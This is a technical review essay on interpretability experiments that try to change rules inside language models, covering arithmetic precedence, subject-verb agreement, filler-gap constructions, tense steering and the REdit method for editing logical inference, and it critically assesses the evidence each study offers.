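Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues' probe for evaluation order, which scored 100%, has a different problem. Each token in Llama attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the times sign are identical in 2 × 3 + 4 and 2 × (3 + 4). The multiplication comes first in one expression and second in the other, so no probe could get both right from those activations. A perfect score means either that the test left out such cases or that the tokeniser joined the bracket to the sign, which would let the probe tell the two apart, but they don't say which.

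Switching off attention in layer 0 led to a 95.7% failure rate, compared with 42.2% for layer 1 and 24.2% for layer 7. It would help to know which wrong answers the model gave. For 3 + 4 × 5, an answer of 35 would suggest that it added before multiplying, while 12 would suggest that it misread the multiplication sign as a plus.

### The partial embedding swap

The edit itself, which they call a partial embedding swap, works on one expression at a time. For 3 + 4 × 5, the target is 35, and the procedure has four steps:

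1. Run the model normally and record the logit of 35.
2. At layer 0, exchange a single entry (one dimension) between the residual vectors at the plus and times signs. Run the rest of the model and record the logit of 35 again. Repeat this for every dimension, each time starting from the original vectors.
3. Rank the dimensions by how much each exchange raised the logit of 35.
4. Exchange the top dimension, then the top two together, then the top three, and stop when 35 becomes the model's answer or the list runs out.

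If $\ell_{35}$ is the logit of 35, the score for dimension $e$ is

$$C_e = \ell_{35}(\text{after exchanging } e) - \ell_{35}(\text{normal run}).$$

The number of dimensions needed at the last step is supposed to measure how compactly the model encodes precedence. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report that the swap changed the model's top answer "in multiple instances" and plot two of them, 2 + 3 × 3 and 4 + 8 ÷ 4, but they give no success rate.

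### A new order, or just new signs?

Exchanging parts of the model's representations of + and × could swap the operators themselves instead of changing their order. Given 3 + 4 × 5, the model would then solve 3 × 4 + 5 by its old rule. Its answer would be 23 if nothing important changed, 35 if the order changed, and 17 if the operators were swapped.

| Expression | Usual rule | Left to right | Addition first | Signs exchanged |
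|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 × 5 | 23 | 35 | 35 | 17 |
| 3 × 4 + 5 | 17 | 17 | 27 | 23 |
| 7 + 2 × 6 | 19 | 54 | 54 | 20 |
| 2 + 3 × 3 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 + 8 ÷ 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

There is a serious possibility that the swap changes the operators themselves. Before layer 0's attention, each vector depends only on its own token, so exchanging every dimension of the two operators' vectors there would give the model exactly the input for 3 × 4 + 5. After attention, the vector at the times sign can carry information about the earlier plus. The vector at the plus sign still can't contain anything about the multiplication, which comes later in the sequence. It can encode that it is a plus after a 3, but not that the addition should be done second. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues place the swap "at layer 0" without specifying whether it happens before or after attention.

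An answer of 35 to 3 + 4 × 5 is evidence against the model simply swapping the two operators. But it doesn't identify the new rule, because working from left to right and adding first both give 35. The expression 3 × 4 + 5 would distinguish them, since working from left to right gives 17 and adding first gives 27.

The published example 2 + 3 × 3 is a poor test because an edited model could answer 9 for two different reasons. It may have exchanged the operators, giving 2 × 3 + 3, or it may have calculated 3 × 3 correctly and failed to add the 2. This coincidence occurs in only 14 of the 729 expressions of the form $a + b \times c$ with digits from 1 to 9. Better tests are easy to find, since in 504 of the 729 the usual rule, adding first, and exchanging the operators give three different answers.

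### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness is that the search picks dimensions because they raise the logit of 35, then counts an output of 35 as a success. The vectors in this model have 3,072 entries, so the search has many dimensions to choose from and might also be able to produce 34, which no rule of arithmetic gives. Running the same search with arbitrary targets would show how much of its success is related to precedence.

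The search also starts again for each expression. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues don't report whether the dimensions that work for 3 + 4 × 5 also work for 7 + 2 × 6, or whether the model can still add 3 and 4. Their activation edit changes some individual answers. It may also change the rule, but nobody has yet shown that it carries over to a second expression.

A fairly simple experiment could settle this. Researchers would use a few hundred expressions to choose one set of dimensions, then swap that same set in new expressions. For 7 + 2 × 6, they would count how often the model answers 19, 54, 20 or something else, and compare that with swapping the same number of random dimensions. If the order has changed, most answers should be 54, while 7 + 2 and 2 × 6 on their own should still give 9 and 12. If most answers are 20, the swap has exchanged the operators.

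A cleaner edit could replace the vector at the times sign in 3 + 4 × 5, after attention, with the one from (3 + 4) × 5. The operator is the same in both, so a change in the answer from 23 to 35 would be much better evidence about order, provided the edit worked across many expressions. The dataset already contains the bracketed versions.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made a related repair in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced each MLP with a *transcoder*, a substitute network that produces nearly the same output from a few active features, which are easier to interpret. The model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) in writing. It correctly got 14 for the inner bracket, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication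 and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and got the right answer, 147.

They present this as a single case, not a general solution. The edit suppressed multiplication at a step where they already knew multiplying was wrong, and it would do harm at a step where multiplication should come next. Its aim was to correct a lapse in following the rule, not to change the rule.

### Is there one precedence rule to edit?

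All of this assumes the model has something like a precedence rule in one place. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, give some reason to doubt it. They gave five models a calculation task, with expressions such as 2 × 1 + 3, and a parsing task, in which the model only had to identify the part to calculate first, such as "2 × 5" in 6 + 2 × 5. They took the 2.5% of connections that mattered most to each task as its circuit, then tested how well each circuit did the other task. A score of 1 means the circuit alone fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer.

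If calculating an expression includes a parsing step, the calculation circuit should be able to parse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the calculation circuit scored 0.43 on parsing, not far below the parsing circuit's 0.51, but the circuit for matching a verb to its subject scored 0.40, so the 0.43 is little evidence that calculation includes parsing. The parsing circuit scored 0.29 on calculation, half the calculation circuit's 0.58. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models have no fixed circuit for parsing arithmetic, and that they may compute several terms at once.

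This isn't conclusive, because the model may use different mechanisms to name the part of an expression that comes first and to calculate it first. The calculation task also includes expressions such as 13 − 4 + 9, where precedence doesn't matter, so its circuit may include too little of whatever handles precedence.

Researchers disagree about how orderly the arithmetic is on simpler problems. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe it as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on problems with two numbers. A typical neuron responds to a narrow pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of the matching answers. The model produces the right answer because many of these small increases add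 up. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more like an algorithm. They model the vector for a number $a$ as a matrix times

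$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each period $T$ places the number at an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 468 degrees, which is the same position as 108 degrees, or 3, the last digit of 13. The longer period and the linear term $a$ give the size of the answer.

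In GPT-J, restoring only this part of a number's vector in a corrupted run raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for restoring the whole vector. The fit was at least as good for subtracting 23, but worse for some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, restoring this part raised the correct answer's logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the whole vector, and a generic summary of the same size did better. The evidence for a neat algorithm is therefore weaker for multiplication than for addition, and the rule "multiply before adding" involves both.

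The two accounts can be reconciled. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then turns 14 into February. The neurons fall into groups, each handling a circle with a particular period. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a narrow heuristic on its own, but it also belongs to the group for the circle with period 2. Editing these neurons would affect calendar calculations as well as sums.

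Addition and multiplication seem to use partly different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) found that the same layers of GPT-J mattered most for all four operations, but Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Their errors also differ. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that a model of addition errors, which predicts mistakes near the point where a digit carries over, fitted multiplication errors worse than a flat line. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern.

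The order of steps may not depend on all these neurons. A model could use hundreds of heuristics to add and multiply but determine at an earlier stage which numbers to combine, and a small edit there could change the order without affecting the calculations. Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, so those heads would be a natural place to look. But they tested only problems with one operation, where the order of operations doesn't arise.

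An edit at that earlier stage would also be more likely to leave answers to word problems unchanged. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama 3 models use many of the same late neurons for symbols, word problems and Python code. Copying those neurons' activations from a correct run in one format fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions in another. The copied activations may already carry the answer, so this doesn't show that the model calculates the same way in each format. But it suggests that changing the shared neurons to alter the answer to 3 + 4 × 5 could also alter the answer to a word problem about three loose apples and four bags of five.

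An edit found using "3 + 4 × 5" may have little effect on "three plus four times five", especially in a model that handles digits and words with mostly different neurons. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on addition and subtraction. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% with digits and 36.4% with English number words, and models whose circuits for the two formats overlapped more did better on the words.

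## Can grammatical rules be changed inside a model?

In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. This rule, subject-verb agreement, is convenient for testing edits because researchers can check it by comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are". It also depends on the structure of the sentence, not just word order, so *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) used it to test recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. A network trained specifically to predict the verb's number was wrong only 17% of the time even when four nouns of the opposite number came before the verb. An ordinary language model did worse than chance on the harder cases, as one would expect if it often matched the verb to a nearer noun.

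### The rule and its input

The agreement rule takes the subject's number as input and gives a verb form. One kind of edit changes the input, so that the model treats "keys" as singular and applies its usual rule. Another changes the rule, for example by making every verb agree with the nearest noun. Both edits produce "the keys to the cabinet is", so a researcher can't tell from that example which edit was made.

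| Start of sentence | Usual rule | Subject's number flipped | Nearest-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | is | are |
| The key to the cabinet | is | are | is |

The two edits give different verbs only when both nouns have the same number. Those sentences are easy for an unedited model, but they are needed to tell the two edits apart.

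A third edit could reverse the rule, so that plural subjects take singular verbs. This would produce the same verbs as an edit that made the model treat singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular. Pronouns might distinguish the two edits, since a model that treats "keys" as singular should later call them "it", while a model with only the verb rule reversed should still say "they".

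### Early experiments

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units in a recurrent network that track whether the subject is singular or plural. They set each unit to zero in turn and found two with large effects. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Accuracy on the simplest sentences hardly fell, because other units also carry number over short distances. These units encode the number of the last noun, whether or not it is the subject.

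Removing unit 776 damaged the network's agreement rule but did not make the network follow the nearest noun instead. Accuracy was 48.0% for phrases like "the boys near the car" and fell from 99.0% to 78.3% for phrases like "the boys near the cars". If the network had followed the nearest noun, accuracy would have been near 0% for the first and stayed near 99.0% for the second. *Under the Hood* (2018) describes an earlier experiment that altered a recurrent network's internal representation to make its verbs agree with their subjects more often.

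Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied causal methods to transformers in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They first measured how much the verb depends on the subject by changing the subject from singular to plural or back. Let $y$ be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. The total effect of the change is

$$\text{TE} = \frac{1}{y_{\text{singular}}\; y_{\text{plural}}} - 1.$$

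A model that prefers the right form by 50 to 1 in both versions scores 2,499. GPT-2 models of various sizes scored between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent, and lower when a phrase containing another noun separated them.

Finlayson and colleagues then replaced the value of one neuron at a time with its value from the sentence with the other subject, which changes part of the rule's input. They found two mechanisms in GPT-2, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. Editing only one mechanism could therefore miss many of the sentences the rule covers.

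### Moving a word into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed a different input in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb belongs to "skater", because "the officers love" is a relative clause and the blank is outside it. If a model wrongly places the blank inside the clause, the ordinary agreement rule should make the verb match "officers". Their method, AlterRep, tests this in BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in blanks using the words on both sides:

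1. Collect the model's vectors for words inside and outside relative clauses. The same word appears in both groups, so that the difference is not a matter of vocabulary. All the verbs are in the past tense, which in English rarely shows number.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and keep the direction it uses. Remove that direction from the vectors and train another classifier on what is left. Repeat until there are eight directions at right angles to each other.
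3. Run the model on a test sentence, stop at one layer, and split the vector $h$ at the blank into its parts along the eight directions and a remainder, $h_N$.
4. Make all eight parts point to the "inside" side, and multiply them by a strength $\alpha$, which Ravfogel and colleagues set to 4.
5. Let the remaining layers run and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If $w_1, \ldots, w_8$ are the directions, each of length 1, the edited vector is

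$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

A part of size −0.5, which indicates "outside", becomes +2, as does a part of size +0.5. Changing the plus sign before the sum to a minus gives $h^-$, which places the blank firmly outside the clause.

In the 12-layer version of BERT, the wrong verb originally received 8% of the probability when the two nouns differed in number. Moving the blank into the clause raised that probability by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Moving the blank further outside lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but it had little room to fall. On sentences that the model had originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points. Eight random directions produced only small changes with no clear pattern.

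The edit affected the model's choice of verb, but even where the effect was strongest, the model still favoured the right verb on average. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less strongly. The classifiers could detect clause boundaries at every layer, but editing the boundary information affected the verb as predicted only in the middle layers.

This edit changes which noun counts as the subject but leaves the agreement rule alone. Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change in sentences without relative clauses or in those where the two nouns had the same number. This is good evidence that the edit is local, but a rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce the same result. In their examples, such as "The officer ___ nice", the nearest noun is already the subject. Sentences like "the key to the cabinets", which have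 a misleading noun but no relative clause, would have been a better control.

### Turning singular into plural

More recent work often uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a much larger set. People can often give a feature a name, such as "plural noun".

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to map subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small research model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because some of the nodes are error terms, which contain everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

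The circuit for agreement across a relative clause has two pathways. One detects the subject's number and generally promotes matching verbs, and the other carries that number to the end of the clause. Switching off only a few nodes eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. As with the recurrent network, this removes agreement without adding another rule.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) changed a subject's grammatical number inside the model by swapping feature values between matching singular and plural subjects. Removing plural features made the model produce singular verbs. Adding them to a singular subject produced plural verbs, but less readily, and features for "singular" had weaker effects. They conclude that the model marks plurals and represents singular as the absence of that mark. Results were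 similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The score also penalizes side effects. It covers 367 pairs of verb forms and falls if an edit makes a verb more or less likely overall, or changes the total probability of words that aren't verbs. For example, an edit should turn "makes" into "make" without turning it into "say". Using a single number makes the size of each side effect harder to see, but it stops a destructive edit from scoring well.

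They also found that raising a certain feature in a late layer strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs after a relative clause. But in normal runs, that feature followed the noun inside the clause, not the subject, so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the subject. In general, then, a successful edit isn't enough to show that someone has found the rule the model uses.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers for how much of subject-verb agreement a small edit can control. They reduced the main route for agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons build up the grammatical number (singular or plural) at the subject, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb form.

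Normally, the average log-odds in favour of the right verb are +3.48, or about 32 to 1. Replacing the subject with its singular or plural counterpart changes this to −3.48. Leaving the subject alone and exchanging only the activations in the small circuit changed it to −2.29, or about 10 to 1 for the other form. The circuit therefore achieved

$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 83\%$$

of the effect of changing the subject. The figure was between 80% and 89% for sentences with relative clauses and 82% for sentences from Wikipedia, though the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. Within the head, a single direction carried essentially all the number information that mattered. The neurons at the subject also fit Solinsky and Pakhomov's account, because they respond strongly to plurals and treat singulars much like words that aren't nouns.

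These edits generalise well, but they change the subject's number, and the rule then works normally on the false input. The location is also specific to a model and even to a stage of its training. Early in training, two other heads in Pythia-1B were mainly responsible for this function, although the model's agreement was already about as good as it was later.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that some of these inputs are shared between languages. They trained linear probes to detect number, gender, tense and other properties in 23 languages. When they removed Llama 3 8B features that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average performance fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

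The researchers then held one feature at an unusually high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted grammatical property, such as turning present tense into past, and according to the probes it rarely changed the others. But for some properties one feature was not enough, they had to tune the strength for each property and language, and some outputs became nonsense.

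### A word that is missing from its usual place

Agreement is only one way that distant words depend on each other. In "I know who the man liked", "who" stands for the person he liked, so nothing needs to follow the verb. In "I know that the man liked", the sentence needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call the first pattern a *filler-gap* construction, with "who" as the filler and the empty place after "liked" as the gap.

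Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether Pythia models handle seven such constructions in the same way. They took a vector $b$ from a sentence without a gap and a vector $s$ from a matching sentence with one, then exchanged only the part along a learned direction $a$ of length 1:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a.$$

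For example, if $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $s = (-1, 5)$, the result is $(-1, 1)$. The first number comes from $s$, the vector for the sentence with the gap, and the second is unchanged from $b$. The vector $a$ was trained so that this replacement makes the model predict the ending that fits the other sentence.

A direction trained on six of the constructions also worked on the seventh. In single-clause sentences, its effect on the seventh was significantly larger than on two controls, one of them subject-verb agreement, at every position tested. It worked less well when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even though the grammar is the same. Directions from single-clause sentences also transferred poorly to much of a two-clause sentence. These results are good evidence that the constructions share a variable, roughly "a filler has not yet been matched with its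 gap", but not that this variable behaves identically everywhere. Again, the edit sets the variable, and the model applies its usual rule to it.

A direction trained to produce certain words might make the model output those words regardless of the grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by pairing the same sentences with arbitrary target words. An intervention that works through grammar should have little effect on those targets.

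### Tense, aspect and fluency

The agreement experiments on single verbs don't show what happens to the rest of the text. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences, steering their tense (past, present or future) and aspect (the difference between "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven"). At each new token, they added a direction for the target tense or aspect to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

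An output counted as a success if a probe detected the target property and the text was neither repetitive nor missing a verb. For random sentences, tense steering succeeded 94% of the time on Llama and 96% on Qwen, while aspect steering succeeded 66% and 51% of the time. When the prompt called for a different tense or aspect, for example by asking the model to repeat a sentence, success rates ranged from 18% to 73%. These are the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, so an untuned edit would probably do worse.

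The text stayed fairly fluent by the usual measure, *perplexity*, which is low when a model can predict a text well, but its meaning sometimes changed. Steering Llama towards the future changed its sentence "The sun is shining brightly in the sky" to "I'm going to the store to buy some milk". The new sentence is fluent and refers to the future, but an edit that changed only the tense would have produced a sentence that was still about the sun.

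In a small set of examples that Klerings and colleagues examined by hand, steering worked better when applied only just before the verb. This turned "It is snowing" into "It was snowing", while also steering over the final tokens produced "It was a day". Steering changes which tense the model uses, but the model still follows the same English rules to form it.

### Making the verb follow another noun

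In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) came closest to changing the agreement rule. The smallest GPT-2 has four attention heads that usually give most weight to a verb's subject when the model processes the verb. Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend only to another noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". If the model depends on these heads to find the subject, it should then prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word.

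Timkey and Linzen put the results on a scale where 1 means the model behaves as if "flower" were the only noun and 0 means it behaves as if "bed" were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still clearly favoured the real subject. The effect was also not clearly specific to these heads, because interfering with four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations. A second measure, based on all possible next words, gave somewhat better evidence that the effect was specific, since random heads had the larger effect in 3.5% of simulations. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information about the subject may also reach the verb by other routes.

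Even a score of 0 would not have shown that the model was following a nearest-noun rule. The verb was already in the prompt, so the experiment tested which noun the model was describing, not which verb form it would choose. The researchers also picked the other noun for the heads in each sentence, whereas a model with a new rule would have to find the nearest noun by itself. They tested only one construction, so the result provides little information about side effects elsewhere.

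Reversing the rule may be easier than redirecting it. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an edit that reflects the model's vector across a single direction for grammatical number, turning singular into plural and plural into singular. Each reflection changes an input, but applying it at every verb amounts to a new rule under which verbs disagree with their subjects. The edit switches on only when the combined probability of "is", "are", "was" and "were" is high enough. This condition is what protects the rest of the text, so the protection is not evidence that the direction affects only agreement.

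No published weight edit seems to give a language model a different rule of English grammar. One weight edit let a small network use "jump" in longer commands, but it added a word to an artificial language and kept the language's existing rules.

The circuit in Pythia-1B suggests how one might try. Suppose $W$ is the matrix that produces the head's values, $a$ is the direction that carries number, and $m$ is the midpoint between singular and plural along it. A permanent reflection would be

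$$W' = W - 2a\,(W^T a)^T,$$

together with a constant vector $2ma$ added to the output. This is a rank-one edit, like ROME's, but it applies to every subject instead of one stored key. If it worked, the model would write "the keys is" and "the key are". It could also disturb anything else that the head carries in that direction.

Making the verb agree with the nearest noun would require a different edit, to the weights that determine where the head attends. The GPT-2 results suggest that this edit would only partly work, though it might work better in Pythia-1B, where a single head carries more of the number information. A successful edit would make the model follow "the keys to the cabinet" with "is" and still follow "the keys to the cabinets" with "are".

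## Can one rule of logical inference be changed without disturbing the others?

Most of the grammar edits changed what the model took the subject to be, and its agreement rule then worked as usual. Lei and colleagues tried to change a model's logical rules themselves by editing its weights. Their method, REdit, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, first retrains the model so that its rules depend on parts of the network that overlap less, and then edits one of those rules.

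### A rule as a template

Each reasoning pattern is a template of premises and a goal. The model should answer "true" if the premises prove the goal, "false" if they prove its opposite, and "N/A" if they prove neither. In one example, the model wrongly treats the absence of bleeding as proof that there is no aneurysm. The right answer is "N/A", because there may be swelling.

This is hard to repair without disturbing other rules because neighbouring inference patterns look so similar. In each row below, the premises also include that an aneurysm always causes bleeding or swelling.

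| Further premise | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bleeding | Is there an aneurysm? | N/A |
| No bleeding and no swelling | Is there an aneurysm? | False |
| An aneurysm but no bleeding | Is there swelling? | True |
| Bleeding | Is there an aneurysm? | N/A |

The second row is an example of *modus tollens*, the rule that if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. Lei and colleagues say that an edit to a faulty neighbouring rule has to leave this one intact. Teaching the model to answer N/A whenever a symptom is missing would correct its answer in the first row but make its answer in the second row wrong.

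Their questions come from ContextHub, a benchmark that Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Disentangling Logic*. A program generated the logical templates, and Claude 3 Opus filled them with statements from 11 subject areas. A twelfth category uses meaningless strings of letters. Each template has five versions in each of the 12 categories, which makes 60 questions. In one example, the premises are that land that has experienced uplift or erosion will have tall, steep mountains, and that this area has none. The question is whether erosion has shaped the area. The answer is "false" by modus tollens, regardless of whether the geology is correct.

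### Stronger edits reach further and do more damage

Lei and colleagues observed the trade-off between generality and locality in simple edits to Qwen2.5-3B, each made by fine-tuning on a single question. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, from 0.00001 to 0.0002. Higher rates increased generality but reduced locality.

One explanation for the trade-off between generality and locality is that the patterns share mechanisms inside the model, so a change large enough to reach every case of one pattern also affects related patterns. Another is that a strong edit may just make the model answer "false" more often. This would raise generality, because every question from the edited template has the same right answer, but lower locality, because other templates have different right answers. The trade-off would then appear even if the model had learned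 nothing about logic. Counting how often the new mistakes on other patterns repeat the trained answer would help to separate the two explanations.

### Do overlapping circuits predict interference?

To test the idea of shared machinery, Lei and colleagues compared the patterns' circuits, which they mapped with *edge attribution patching*. If $s$ is the log-probability of the right answer and $v_e$ is the vector that a connection, or edge, $e$ carries, the estimated effect of corrupting that edge is

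$$\text{EAP}(e) = \nabla_{v_e} s \cdot \left(v_e^{\text{corrupted}} - v_e^{\text{clean}}\right).$$

Suppose the edge carries (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (0.5, 3). The estimate is 0.5 × (−2) + 3 × 0 = −1, so corrupting this edge should divide the probability of the right answer by about 2.7.

Attribution patching is attractive because it is fast. Real activation patching needs a separate run for every edge, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 of them, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes those effects are linear. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) acknowledges that the estimate fails where the gradient is zero. In one bad case that Hanna and colleagues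 found, subject-verb agreement, the method's circuits did not reproduce GPT-2's behaviour at all until they contained 1,000 edges. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs worked much better, but Lei and colleagues used the basic version.

The corrupted input keeps the premises but changes the question to ask about the first statement, in order to compare inferring an answer with looking it up. In the mountain example, though, the first statement is about uplift, and ruling out uplift takes the same inference as ruling out erosion. For templates like this one, the comparison may cancel out much of the rule's effect, which it is meant to reveal.

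The selection used ten questions per pattern and kept the top 5% of edges, those that most support the right answer. It leaves out the edges that push the model towards a wrong answer, which may matter more to an edit when the model gets a rule wrong.

The next step was to measure how far apart two circuits are. If $w_i(e)$ is the importance of an edge to pattern $i$, one of their measures is the weighted Jaccard distance:

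$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min(w_i(e),\, w_j(e))}{\sum_e \max(w_i(e),\, w_j(e))}.$$

If three edges have importance 4, 2 and 0 for one pattern and 2, 2 and 2 for another, the minimums add up to 4 and the maximums to 8, so the distance is 0.5. The second measure, edit distance, adds up the differences $|w_i(e) - w_j(e)|$ and divides by the same sum of maximums. This formula is the same as the first apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The third measure, optimal transport, is different because it measures the least work needed to turn one circuit's weights into the other's, where moving weight between distant parts of the network takes more work.

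Finally, they edited one pattern $i$ at a time and recorded how much accuracy on each other pattern $j$ changed:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = \left|\,\text{Acc}_j(\text{after}) - \text{Acc}_j(\text{before})\,\right|.$$

The closer two patterns' circuits were, the more an edit to one pattern tended to affect the other. The correlation kept the same sign across amounts of editing, random seeds and subsets of the data. Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to circuit overlap.

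### Why "law" is too strong

Lei and colleagues report this correlation for one model with 3 billion parameters, and probably for few patterns. They list 360 questions at level 1, their easiest, and 600 at level 2. At 60 questions per template, that is six patterns at level 1 and ten at level 2. Six patterns give only 15 pairwise distances, and each pattern contributes to five of them, so the data points are far from independent. A downward-sloping line also doesn't establish proportionality.

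The measure of interference ignores the sign of the change, so an edit that improves a neighbouring pattern counts the same as one that damages it. The measure also depends on direction, because editing modus tollens might affect another rule more than editing that rule affects modus tollens. The distance between two circuits is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Hanna and colleagues found a clear asymmetry between two circuits in GPT-2, one for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) and one for naming a capital's country. The circuits shared 58% of their components, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals and the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on categories, where 1 means full performance. Across all their pairs of tasks, overlap correlated at 0.86 with how well one task's circuit performed the other task. But much of that correlation came from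 pairs with very high or very low overlap, and moderate overlap predicted little.

Some of the overlap between circuits is probably generic. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared circuits for 200 separate facts in GPT-2 Large and found far more overlap than between random sets of components matched for size. Surface similarity could also explain part of the correlation. Two templates with the same number of statements, similar wording and the same right answer may well use similar circuits, and an edit to one may spill over to the other because the questions look alike.

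REdit itself provides better evidence than a correlation, because Lei and colleagues intervened on the circuits. When they moved the circuits of different patterns apart, edits interfered less across patterns and carried over more within them. But the training that moved the circuits also changed other things about the model, so the separation may not explain the whole effect.

### Reshaping the model before editing it

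REdit's first stage trains the whole model to keep its circuits apart. It has four ingredients:

1. *Contrastive reshaping.* For each pattern, the method computes edge-importance vectors from two small groups of questions. Training makes these two vectors more alike and pushes them away from the vectors of other patterns.
2. *Meta-learning.* The method takes five training steps on each of two comparisons, starting from the same weights, then moves the model towards the average of the two results. This favours changes that help with more than one comparison, in the hope that they will also help with patterns not used in training.
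3. *Protecting predictions.* A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer probabilities on questions it already gets right.
4. *Protecting the weights.* Before each update, the method removes half of the part that lies along a chosen gradient.

The contrastive loss for a group $i$, its partner $i^+$ and the other patterns $j$ is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{c(i,\,i^+)}}{e^{c(i,\,i^+)} + \sum_j e^{c(i,\,j)}},$$

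where $c$ is the cosine similarity between two importance vectors. With one other pattern, similarities of 0.9 to the partner and 0.8 to the other pattern give a loss of 0.64. Moving them to 0.95 and 0.2 lowers it to 0.39.

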